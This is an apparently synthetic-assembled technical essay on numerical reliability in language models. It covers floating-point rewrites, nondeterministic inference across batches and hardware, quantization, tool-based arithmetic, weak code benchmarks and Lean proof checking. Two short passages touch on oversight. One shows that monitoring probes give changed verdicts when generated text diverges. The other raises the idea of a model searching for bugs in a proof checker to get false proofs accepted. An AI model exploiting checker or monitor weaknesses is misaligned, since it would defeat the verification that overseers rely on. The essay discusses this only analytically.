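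A model's success in the study is easiest to see in the term 1 − cos u. When u is 10^(−8), the cosine is so close to 1 that double precision rounds it to 1, and the subtraction gives 0. The correct value is 5 × 10^(−17). The identity

1 − cos u = 2 sin²(u/2)

removes the subtraction and gives the right answer. This suits a language model well, because the identity is in every trigonometry textbook and the model only has to notice that it applies.

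The failure involves an expression with three cases:

- x¹⁰ − y³/(2x¹⁰), if x¹⁰ is below about −1.5 × 10^29
- √(x²⁰ + y³), if x¹⁰ is below about 5.6 × 10^29
- x¹⁰ + y³/(2x¹⁰), otherwise

The first case never occurs, because x¹⁰ can't be negative. The third formula closely approximates the second for large x and avoids squaring a huge number. At x = 1 and y = −0.5, the second case applies and the answer is √0.875, or about 0.935. The rewrite by Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, gives √1.125, or about 1.061, as if y³ were positive. The rewrite may well calculate √1.125 very accurately, but that isn't the value of the original expression.

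### Accurate answers to a different problem

Phi-4's mistake was common. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether rewrites kept the original's meaning, and over 46% failed even for the best model, while 85.7% failed for the worst. A user who takes a single rewrite from one of these models therefore has less than a 54% chance of getting a formula that passes this check, regardless of how accurate the formula is. The 67.2% above does not measure that chance.

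An earlier version of the paper shows why the check matters. It covered six models and 2,470 expressions, and measured whether each rewrite was numerically stable without requiring it to mean the same thing. One of its two case studies presented this expression as a success for Qwen3:

x(x − 1)e^(2y) / fmod(e^y, √cos y)²

Here fmod gives the remainder after dividing the first number by the second. Qwen3 replaced the whole denominator with cos y, and the new formula scored 100% for accuracy. But at x = 2 and y = 1, the original is about 56.1 and the rewrite is about 27.4. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so the two denominators are never equal, and the formulas can give the same value only when x is 0 or 1.

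The score was perfect because the test compared the rewrite in double precision with the same rewrite in high precision, so replacing any formula with the number 5 would also have scored perfectly. The earlier version reported that at least one model fixed 97.9% of the expressions that Herbie could not, compared with 61.2% in the revision. The revision also used different models and expressions, so its stricter check may not explain the whole drop.

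### What sampled inputs can establish

The check on meaning also relies on sampled inputs. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two expressions are equal if they contain functions such as sines and exponentials. If a rewrite gives a different result at one input, and the difference is more than rounding, it has changed the meaning. But a rewrite that passes at every sampled input may still be wrong at others.

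Suppose a rewrite matches the exact value of the original at 256 random inputs, the number that the earlier version used to measure accuracy. The formula in the first section then gives a lower bound of 98.8% on the share of such inputs for which the rewrite is correct. However, randomly drawn floating-point numbers can be very different from the inputs a user expects.

Herbie, for instance, treats every floating-point number in the range as equally likely. These numbers are packed much more densely near zero, so only about 0.1% of those between 0 and 1 are above 0.5. If a tester drew 256 inputs this way, there would be a 78% chance that none were above 0.5, so a rewrite that was wrong for every number from 0.5 to 1 would usually pass. Herbie's manual warns that the tool may accept a rewrite that is slightly better below 0.5 and much worse above it, and recommends setting a minimum size for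 the inputs.

Phi-4's rewrite could similarly pass tests despite being wrong. If its only mistake was treating y³ as positive, it would agree with the original at every positive y, and a test using lengths or prices might never include a negative y. The identity for 1 − cos u has a short proof that covers every u. But the proof shows only that the two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, so a programmer still needs a separate argument about rounding.

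Testers can also search for inputs that cause large errors instead of sampling at random. Nguyen and colleagues had models do this for 21 numerical routines, with inputs between −100 and 100, and compared them with FPGen, a conventional search tool. On a routine for weighted variance, Phi-4 found an input with an error about twice the size of the correct answer, while the largest error FPGen found was a few parts in a trillion. On a routine that adds up a list of numbers, FPGen found an error as large as the answer itself, while the largest error any model found was about two parts in a million.

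Phi-4's worst input for that simple sum gave a final error of only 1.5 parts in 10 trillion. But partway through the addition, the running total was off by 100% of its correct value, and later terms masked the error.

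## The same question answered on different hardware

A language model's own calculations include floating-point sums with thousands of terms. The order in which a server adds those terms can depend on its hardware and on how many requests it is handling, and a different order can give a different total. A model may therefore answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even with greedy decoding.

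### Why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). Floating-point addition lacks this property, called associativity. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart.

| Order | After the first addition | Final result in BF16 |
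|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | about 0.0043 | 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, both small numbers are rounded away because each is less than half the 0.0078 step. In the first row, they add up to more than half a step, so the total rounds up. FP32 gives the same result in both orders here, but with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last digits of the FP32 result too.

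Longer sums can have many possible totals, depending on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay that Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, takes eight numbers: 1, 10^(−2), 10^(−5), 10^(−10) and their negatives. The exact total is 0, but adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all within about 10^(−16) of zero.

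### How a rounding error changes the text

A small error in a token's score, or logit, doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks when one token is far ahead of the others, but it can when the top two are nearly tied. If the pick changes, a different token becomes part of the model's input, so the model generates the rest of its answer from different text.

Yuan and colleagues show two runs at the point where one such swap separated them:

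| Token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. "Know" was therefore ahead by ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, in the first run and practically level in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, moving one by a single step would be enough to explain the swap.

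*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the probabilities vary. Servers usually process several requests in a batch. The researchers ran each test question 50 times in batches with other randomly chosen questions, and compared the runs only up to the point where their texts diverged. They used four open models on four kinds of processor, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei.

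About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but most of these were close to zero in every run. The variation was much larger for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The reason is easiest to see with only two possible tokens. If the leading token's score is higher by g, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

and a small change δ in g changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99.9% by only 0.01 points. The scores themselves varied about equally for likely and unlikely tokens.

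In a short sum, a model that gives the first token of 8,522 a probability of 99.9% will almost always write it, whatever other requests are in the batch. It will write a wrong token just as consistently if that token has a probability of 99.9%, so a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Long written reasoning is more likely to vary because it usually includes many points where two tokens are almost equally probable. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could be used to estimate how vulnerable a reply is to this variation. They ran every model in BF16 on a single processor, so the variation could be different with several processors or another number format.

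### Twelve ways to run the same model

Yuan and colleagues tested how much such differences affect benchmark scores. They used four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, including two that write out long reasoning. Each model answered the same questions under greedy decoding in twelve settings, which combined two types of GPU (the processors that run most language models), two or four GPUs at once, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across these settings on AIME'24, a set of mathematics competition problems.

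| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

(The paper prints some of the zeros as values such as 5.8 × 10^(−17), which are presumably rounding errors in the calculation of the standard deviation.)

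AIME'24 has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points, or about five problems. That is still enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

BF16 mainly made scores less repeatable and did not consistently lower them. In the six settings that used A100 GPUs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the AIME problems in BF16, with an average of 13.7, and 13 every time in FP32. The error-bar formula from the first section gives about 9 percentage points for a model that gets 45% of 30 randomly drawn problems right, so the choice of machine affected this model's score about as much as a new draw of problems would.

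The replies differed more than the scores. In BF16, this model gave at least two different replies to every AIME problem across the twelve settings, and the first difference came after about 46 tokens on average. The standard deviation in the length of its replies to the same problem averaged about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers.

FP32 made differing replies rare on most tests but did not eliminate them. On MATH500, replies from the DeepSeek-Qwen model diverged on 99.6% of problems in BF16 and on either 2.2% or 5.8% in FP32 (the paper gives both figures). Replies still diverged on 24% of the hardest programming problems in FP32.

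### The cost of more digits

Running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, so all the calculations take place in FP32. In the six A100 settings, the model solved 13 AIME problems every time with LayerCast, the same as with full FP32.

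LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 but about a third more than BF16, and it still has to do the slower FP32 arithmetic. Someone who only wants a trustworthy benchmark score can instead sample answers randomly many times and report the average with error bars. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 random runs on AIME'24, the standard deviation across settings fell below one percentage point for every model and format. Averaging helps to compare models, but it doesn't help a user who asks a question only once.

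### Busy servers rather than racing threads

Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of additions to how a GPU schedules threads, the pieces of a calculation that it works on at the same time. In the usual version of this explanation, each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which thread finishes first. Horace He argues that this is not the main cause. When he multiplied the same two large BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. When a language model writes text, its calculations normally include no additions whose order depends on which thread finishes first.

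The number of requests in a batch does vary. With a large batch, a GPU can give each of its cores a whole sum. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then combine their subtotals. In the BF16 example above, a single core that starts with 1 and adds the two small numbers one at a time gets 1. If one core holds the 1 and another adds the two small numbers together, the combined total is 1.0078125.

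The server may follow the same procedure whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. But a user controls only one of those requests and can't see the others, so the result looks random. He points out that this can happen on any kind of processor, including ordinary CPUs.

To show the effect, he sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model wrote 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. After Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

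Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. But in a calculation, the two nearly tied continuations can be a right digit and a wrong one. A reply that starts with a harmless change of wording may also reach a different conclusion later.

He then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them. The new kernels guarantee the same result only on the same hardware and software, because a different type of GPU or a new version of the software may add in a different order.

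Varying server load could also explain why Dai and Fan's repeated scans of Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different counting capacities. Only Anthropic could check this, because outsiders can't see which other requests were processed in the same batch.

Yuan and colleagues, who compared types and numbers of GPU at each batch size, found that token probabilities varied less with larger batches. Fu and colleagues, who changed the other requests in the batch, found that the probabilities varied more with larger batches. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) compared batches of 4, 8 and 16 and found no steady drift as batch size increased. In the 16-bit formats, the activations for a batch of 4 differed about as much from those for 8 as from those for 16. This suggests that each batch size produces its own pattern of rounding errors, and that a test at one size doesn't show what happens at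 another.

### Monitors and diverging text

Khatri mainly wanted to find out whether rounding differences also disrupt probes. Companies have started to monitor deployed models with probes, which they usually train under a single setting. He trained 768 probes to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of three open models, then tested them at other batch sizes and in other number formats.

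When the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. In FP32, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. The generated text, however, could change. In BF16, a new batch size changed the first token for 2.1% of inputs, and 25% of the paired runs differed by the twentieth token, compared with none in FP32.

Between 0.12% and 0.15% of the probes' verdicts changed on inputs where the generated text stayed the same, compared with 12.9% where it diverged. Rounding errors therefore had little effect on the verdicts unless they changed the text being judged. A probe that looks for arithmetic errors, like those Sun and colleagues trained, would also be judging a different text if the model wrote a different digit on another run, so a warning about one run's answer may not apply to the other's.

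The 25% figure probably overstates how often the answer to a simple sum would change. Khatri gave the models raw film reviews, text messages and general questions to continue, all of which have many reasonable continuations. A sum has only one right answer, so a model that is good at addition should have fewer near-ties. None of these studies measured how often the answer to a simple sum changes with the batch size.

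### Two formats in the same program

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's service made some Claude models give worse answers. One fault involved a mismatch between number formats. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for equivalent results on all three, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports.

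Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains what went wrong on the TPUs. The models calculated token probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU hardware works in FP32. The compiler, which translates the program for the chip, therefore converted some operations to FP32 to make them faster. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from the selection.

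As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4992, which BF16 rounds to 0.5. One step records 0.5 as the highest probability. If the next step uses FP32 and keeps only tokens with at least that probability, it rejects even the most probable token, because 0.4992 is less than 0.5.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for dropped tokens at temperature zero. They removed it on 26 August 2025 while rewriting the code, because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. The bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), also lists Opus 3.

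Unlike ordinary rounding differences, this fault could remove a token that was far more probable than the others, so the software could block the correct digit even when the model gave it nearly all the probability. The evidence that confident answers are stable therefore applies only when the software around the model works properly.

The fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problems users reported. The company has since switched to an exact method for choosing the most probable tokens and moved more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, since a test on a separate machine can miss such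 a fault.

### Rounding the weights

Companies also round a model's weights to save memory, often to 8 or 4 bits each. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes to store them at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. This rounding, called quantization, happens once, before anyone uses the model, so it doesn't make answers vary from one request to the next. But it produces a slightly different model, often under the same name.

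In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues showed that compressed models often had almost the same average accuracy as the originals, even though some right answers had become wrong and some wrong answers had become right. They call these changes flips and recommend reporting how many there are.

Suppose a model gets 800 out of 1,000 questions right. If rounding its weights turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, its accuracy is still 80%, but one question in ten now has a different result. Someone who depended on one of the 50 lost answers would now get a wrong answer, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

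Newer measurements show the same cancellation when the weights stay fixed and only the calculation changes. In Khatri's study, two to nine times as many verdicts changed as the change in accuracy suggested. Yuan and colleagues measured 87.0% accuracy on MATH500, or 435 of 500 problems, under two different BF16 settings, but the model may not have solved the same 435 problems in both.

If the original model gets every problem in a task class right, any flip is a new error, with no corrected mistakes to offset it. A tester who has checked every product up to 99 × 99 should therefore repeat the check after rounding the weights, because a single flip can lower the zero-error horizon while barely changing accuracy. But a model that is always right on a task is often confident, and confident answers are harder to flip.

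Users can't always tell which version of a model they are getting. Fu and colleagues cite research on using a model's outputs to detect whether its provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Ordinary variation between runs makes a switch harder to detect, because a changed answer could also come from a busier server.

### Proofs about real numbers

A proof about a neural network may treat its weights and activations as exact real numbers. The program that people run rounds these numbers, so it computes a different function, which may not have the proven property.

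A very small network could add 10^20 to its input, subtract 10^20 and replace any negative result with 0. Over the real numbers, it returns every positive input unchanged, so one can prove that its output is above 0.05 for all inputs from 0.1 to 1. In double precision, rounding in the first addition removes an input of that size and the output is always 0, so the proof, though correct for real numbers, does not hold for the program.

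Khatri found a less artificial case in Google's Gemma-3-4B, where some activations exceed 65,504, the largest number that FP16 can represent. When he ran the model in FP16, every activation he recorded from the middle of the network onwards was "not a number", as were all its token scores. The same model worked in FP32 and in BF16, which keeps fewer digits than FP16 but covers a far wider range. A proof that the activations are finite over the real numbers would not have ruled out this failure.

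A proof can take rounding into account, as Sah's bound for his FP32 arithmetic circuit does. For a sum of n numbers, the rounding error in any order of addition is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + ... + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error from a single rounding, 2^(−24) in FP32 and 2^(−8) in BF16. With 4,096 numbers, the bound is about 0.024% of the sum of their sizes in FP32. If every addition is rounded to BF16, it is 16 times that sum, which is useless as a guarantee. Real errors are usually much smaller than these bounds, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

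In a full model, errors from each layer also feed into the next, so the proof has to carry the error bounds through dozens of layers. If the correct token's score still leads by more than the largest possible error after the last layer, no order of addition can change the choice. No such proof is possible in BF16 for near-ties such as "know" and "have", because the choice depends on the order of addition.

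## Giving the arithmetic to a calculator, a program or a proof checker

A language model can use a tool call to run arithmetic in an outside program, such as a calculator or code interpreter, and copy the result into its answer. Python's whole numbers can have any number of digits, so a one-line script can add two 100-digit numbers exactly. Tool calls are the best remedy for most of the failures described so far.

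Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code for their 10,000 sums. The model usually wrote a short Python script, and its accuracy didn't decline on long numbers as the other models' did. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't run code or when it miscopied the result.

How much these two errors matter depends on how often the model skips the tool. Let c be the chance that it calls the tool, t the chance that it then enters the sum and copies the result correctly, and u its accuracy without the tool. Its overall accuracy is

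ct + (1 − c)u.

Suppose a model uses a calculator for 98% of problems and gets 99.9% of those right, but gets only 50% right when it doesn't use one, as might happen with long sums. Its overall accuracy is then 98.9%. Skipped calls to the calculator cause about nine in ten of the errors, so making the call compulsory would cut the error rate from 1.1% to 0.1%.

Sato, who left tools out of his search for the smallest failing problem, says a model might skip a tool call because a small multiplication looks easy or, during a long task, to save space in its context. A model with a calculator could therefore get every hundred-digit sum right and still get a three-digit one wrong, although skipping the tool does little harm where the model is nearly always right without it. Sato also cites research in which models' next-token predictions became much less certain just after a tool returned its result,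 and he points out that systems without tools are easier to maintain.

Whether the error rate is too high depends on the use. At 98.9% accuracy, someone who asks for ten sums a month gets a wrong answer about once every nine months, while a company that processes 100,000 a month gets about 1,100 wrong answers. Both can measure their own error rate by testing the whole system, including the calculator, on the sums they need.

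Bie and colleagues object that fixing weaknesses one at a time won't produce a reliable general-purpose system, because nobody can anticipate them all. That may be right, but giving the arithmetic to a separate tool is enough for a user who only needs sums.

However, a calculator can't ensure that a model interprets a question correctly. If an invoice amount should be rounded half up, a model that uses Python's `round` can give the wrong amount without making an arithmetic error.

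### Fixed programs for bank deposits

A developer can also decide when a tool is used, instead of leaving that decision to the model. *CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) does this for questions about fixed deposits, which are savings left with a bank for a set term at an agreed rate. In its system, a language model classifies the question, extracts details such as the amount and the term, plans the calculation and words the reply. Fixed Python programs look up the interest rate, count the days, apply the rules on tax and early withdrawal, and do all the arithmetic.

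They tested the system on 126 questions, 101 of which they classed as calculation-intensive. A numerical answer had to be within one rupee of the correct amount.

| System | Calculation questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFQA with Llama-Scout-17B | 95.54% | 90.87% |
| CIFQA with Llama-70B | 89.60% | not reported |
| CIFQA with Llama-8B | 68.81% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.66% | 86.90% |
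| Gemini 3 | 70.30% | 74.60% |
| GPT-5.3 | 45.05% | 53.57% |

CIFQA scored 12 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on calculations but only four points higher overall, a difference of five questions. Claude correctly answered all 25 questions about the bank's policies, while CIFQA correctly answered 18.

The comparison with the other companies' models is hard to interpret. Parekh and colleagues say in one place that these models could use the tools in their normal chat interfaces, and in another that they had to answer without outside computation. They also say they excluded the 21 questions used to tune CIFQA. But 90.87% is 114.5 out of the full 126 (some answers apparently earned half marks), and no score out of the remaining 105 gives that percentage.

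The three versions of CIFQA provide better evidence about what fixed programs can and can't do. With Llama-8B handling the language, the system got 31% of the calculation questions wrong, although it used the same programs as the best version. The difference must come from what the models passed to the programs or did with the results. For example, if a model misreads a 21-month term as 12 months, the program correctly calculates the interest for 12 months, but the answer to the question is still wrong.

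Parekh and colleagues attribute the errors that remain in the best version mainly to ambiguous policy rules and to occasional mistakes in extracting details or routing questions. The model misrouted only one calculation question. Most of its routing mistakes involved policy questions, where it is less clear whether the answer needs a calculation.

The programs also need the right rules. When the researchers switched off the part that adjusts for leap years and periods that cross a year boundary, the system got only 12 of the 25 affected questions right. On 100,000 rupees at 7%, for example, 90 days of interest come to 1,726.03 rupees if the year has 365 days and 1,721.31 if it has 366. A program that uses the wrong year length will be off by almost five rupees even if it divides correctly.

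### A proved program that fails on long lists

A program carries out a wrong rule as exactly as a right one, so giving it the arithmetic moves the question to the program and its specification. Even a single addition can be wrong there for decades. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes such a case in binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. It finds the middle position with

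mid = (low + high) / 2,

where low and high are the first and last positions still under consideration.

In Java, these positions are usually 32-bit whole numbers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. Suppose low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,400,000,000. Both numbers and their midpoint, 1,300,000,000, are within that limit, but their sum, 2,600,000,000, is not. The sum wraps round to −1,694,967,296, and halving that gives −847,483,648. No list has an item at a negative position, so the program stops with an error. In C, the consequences are unpredictable.

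The computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved a version of this program correct and then tested it for his book *Programming Pearls*. The bug went unnoticed for about two decades because it appears only when the list has roughly a billion items, and nobody expected lists that long when he wrote the book. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it lasted about nine years before it broke someone's program.

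Bentley's reasoning works for ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but Java's `+` can overflow. The formula is safe in Python, whose whole numbers don't overflow, so a language model that correctly translates a Python program into Java line by line can introduce the bug.

Bloch recommends writing low + (high − low) / 2, which avoids computing the large sum. The C standard did not guarantee that his first fix for C would work, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

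### Tests that pass wrong programs

In a binary-search quiz in Communications of the ACM, the early versions of the program were all wrong, and readers only had to find a case where each one failed. For the sixth version, readers had to argue that it was correct.

Benchmarks for code-writing models usually count a program as correct if it passes a fixed set of tests, without requiring an argument that it is correct. If a model has to write a function that adds two numbers and the tests use only positive ones, a function that ignores minus signs would pass.

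*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs, partly with a language model and partly by altering existing inputs. Applied to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, EvalPlus exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), the extended benchmark has about 764 additional tests per problem. A version 47 times smaller caught errors about as well, which suggests that the choice of inputs matters more than their number.

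Newer benchmarks test models on repairing real software, and have had the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study that added tests to one of them, SWE-bench, and found 36 tasks with too few tests and 345 incorrect repairs that had passed.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent successor to EvalPlus. EvalPlus strengthens the tests before anyone submits a solution, whereas TestJack examines each submission and writes tests for requirements that the submission may have missed. It keeps only the tests that a reference solution passes. This removes many bad tests, but it also prevents TestJack from exposing a mistake that the reference solution shares.

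Tests can also be too strict. The audit in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found 141 tasks whose tests required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never mentioned. A correct program can fail such a test because, for example, its error message is worded differently. *SWE-ABS* (2026) therefore rewrites generated tests that depend on incidental details of the reference solution.

### Four ways to check an addition function

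More tests of the same kind only sample more inputs. Other methods can cover a whole class of tasks, but they differ in what they leave out. Suppose a function add(a, b) is specified to return the exact sum of two 32-bit integers but wraps around on overflow, as Java's integer addition does.

**Exhaustive testing** tries every input. There are 2^64 pairs of 32-bit numbers, so at a billion pairs per second the test would take about 585 years. With 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127, there are only 65,536 pairs. A full test shows that a quarter of them, 16,384, have a sum outside that range, but the tester needs correct answers to compare against. If those answers come from another program that wraps around in the same way, every pair passes.

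**Property-based testing** doesn't need an answer key. The tester writes rules that every result should obey, and a computer checks them on many generated inputs. Natural rules for addition are a + b = b + a, a + 0 = a and (a + b) − b = a. But addition with wrap-around obeys all three for every input, just as it passes the test x + x == 2*x.

A better rule is that two positive numbers must have a positive sum. Random positive 32-bit numbers break this rule about half the time, so a few tests would probably reveal the overflow, unless the generator produces only small numbers. But the tests check only the rules that someone thought of, on the inputs that the computer happened to generate.

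Interval bounds replace individual inputs with ranges. If a and b both lie between minus one billion and one billion, their sum lies between minus two billion and two billion, which fits in 32 bits. This calculation rules out overflow for about 4 × 10^18 pairs. It doesn't show that the function adds a and b, since a function that subtracts b from a has the same bounds.

Interval bounds can also raise false alarms. In Bloch's corrected formula, low + (high − low) / 2, a simple range calculation allows low and high − low to both be as large as the largest position at the same time, so it warns of an overflow. That overflow can't happen, because high − low is small whenever low is close to high.

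A **formal proof** derives a claim about all inputs from stated rules. The claim that add(a, b) always equals the exact sum is false, and an automatic solver can find a counterexample. SBV, a library that connects Haskell programs to such solvers, includes the binary-search midpoint formula as an example. The solver finds a counterexample in which low and high are both 2,147,483,647 and the formula gives −1.

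The claim becomes true if it covers only sums that fit into 32 bits. Wrap-around adds or subtracts 2^32 only when the exact sum is out of range, so the result is correct for every permitted pair. This argument does not show that the rest of the program calls add only with such pairs, that the compiler and processor behave as the proof assumes, or that the exact sum is what the user needs, which it isn't if a is in dollars and b is in euros.

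Engineers often combine these methods. According to Lean's website, Amazon did so for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Its engineers modeled Cedar in Lean, the proof-checking language that Mohsenvand also used, and proved security properties of the model. They then compared the results of the model and the production code on the same inputs. The proof covers every input to the model, but the engineers still rely on tests to check that the production code matches it.

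A tester can also apply the first two methods to a language model, as Sato did with exhaustive tests of small products. Useful bounds and proofs are much harder to obtain for billions of learned weights than for a ten-line function, which is a good reason to leave the arithmetic to the function.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Checking a sum with a calculator takes as much work as calculating it, so the calculator might as well do the sum. Many other problems are far easier to check than to solve. For those problems, a model can be useful even if it is usually wrong, as long as something reliable checks each answer.

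Suppose a share r of a model's proposed proofs are valid. A checker accepts all of these, and also accepts an invalid proof with probability f. The share of accepted proofs that are invalid is

(1 − r)f / (r + (1 − r)f).

The model's error rate affects the share of accepted proofs that are invalid only to the extent that the checker accepts invalid proofs. If the checker never does, the share is zero, even for a model that is wrong 99% of the time. If it accepts one in a million invalid proofs and every valid one, about one in 10,000 of the proofs it accepts from that model is invalid.

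The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which a computer normally checks every step down to the basic rules of logic, so nobody had to read all the lines to establish that the theorem is true.

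The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these checkers, con-leche, checked the proof's 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. The independent checks in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also finished without errors.

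These checks would be just as convincing if Claude got half its sums wrong, so they are no evidence that Claude will add the next two numbers correctly.

### What the proof checker leaves open

A proof checker verifies only the statement in the code, so someone has to make sure that this statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A formal version that uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" looks right and compiles. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

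That mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a programmer tries to prove that add(a, b) is correct whenever the inputs are in range, but accidentally requires a to be both smaller and larger than b. No numbers meet this condition, so the claim is true whatever add does, and Lean would accept a valid proof of it.

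The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is unusually safe in this respect. It takes only a few lines and uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to what Claude could prove. Experts had vetted the Mathlib version, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

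Other results require much more checking by people. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. When Xena discussed it in November 2026, no one was known to have checked all of them carefully. The month before, OpenAI had released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

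A proof must also not assume what it is meant to prove. Lean lets users add axioms, or write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof. Sutherland's audit found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The checker itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's official checker and an outdated version of an independent one both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Two unrelated bugs caused this, and developers have since fixed both (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts the value of independent checkers because he knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main checker had missed. The formula above also treats f as fixed, but a model that searched for bugs in the checker could raise f. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann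 con leche*, has seen no AI agent try to exploit such bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under his supervision, and Lean's official checker verified the proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the guarantee still assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler and the software that runs the checker work properly. To reduce the second risk, Breitner made a version in another programming language, Rust, where the same compiler bug is very unlikely. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

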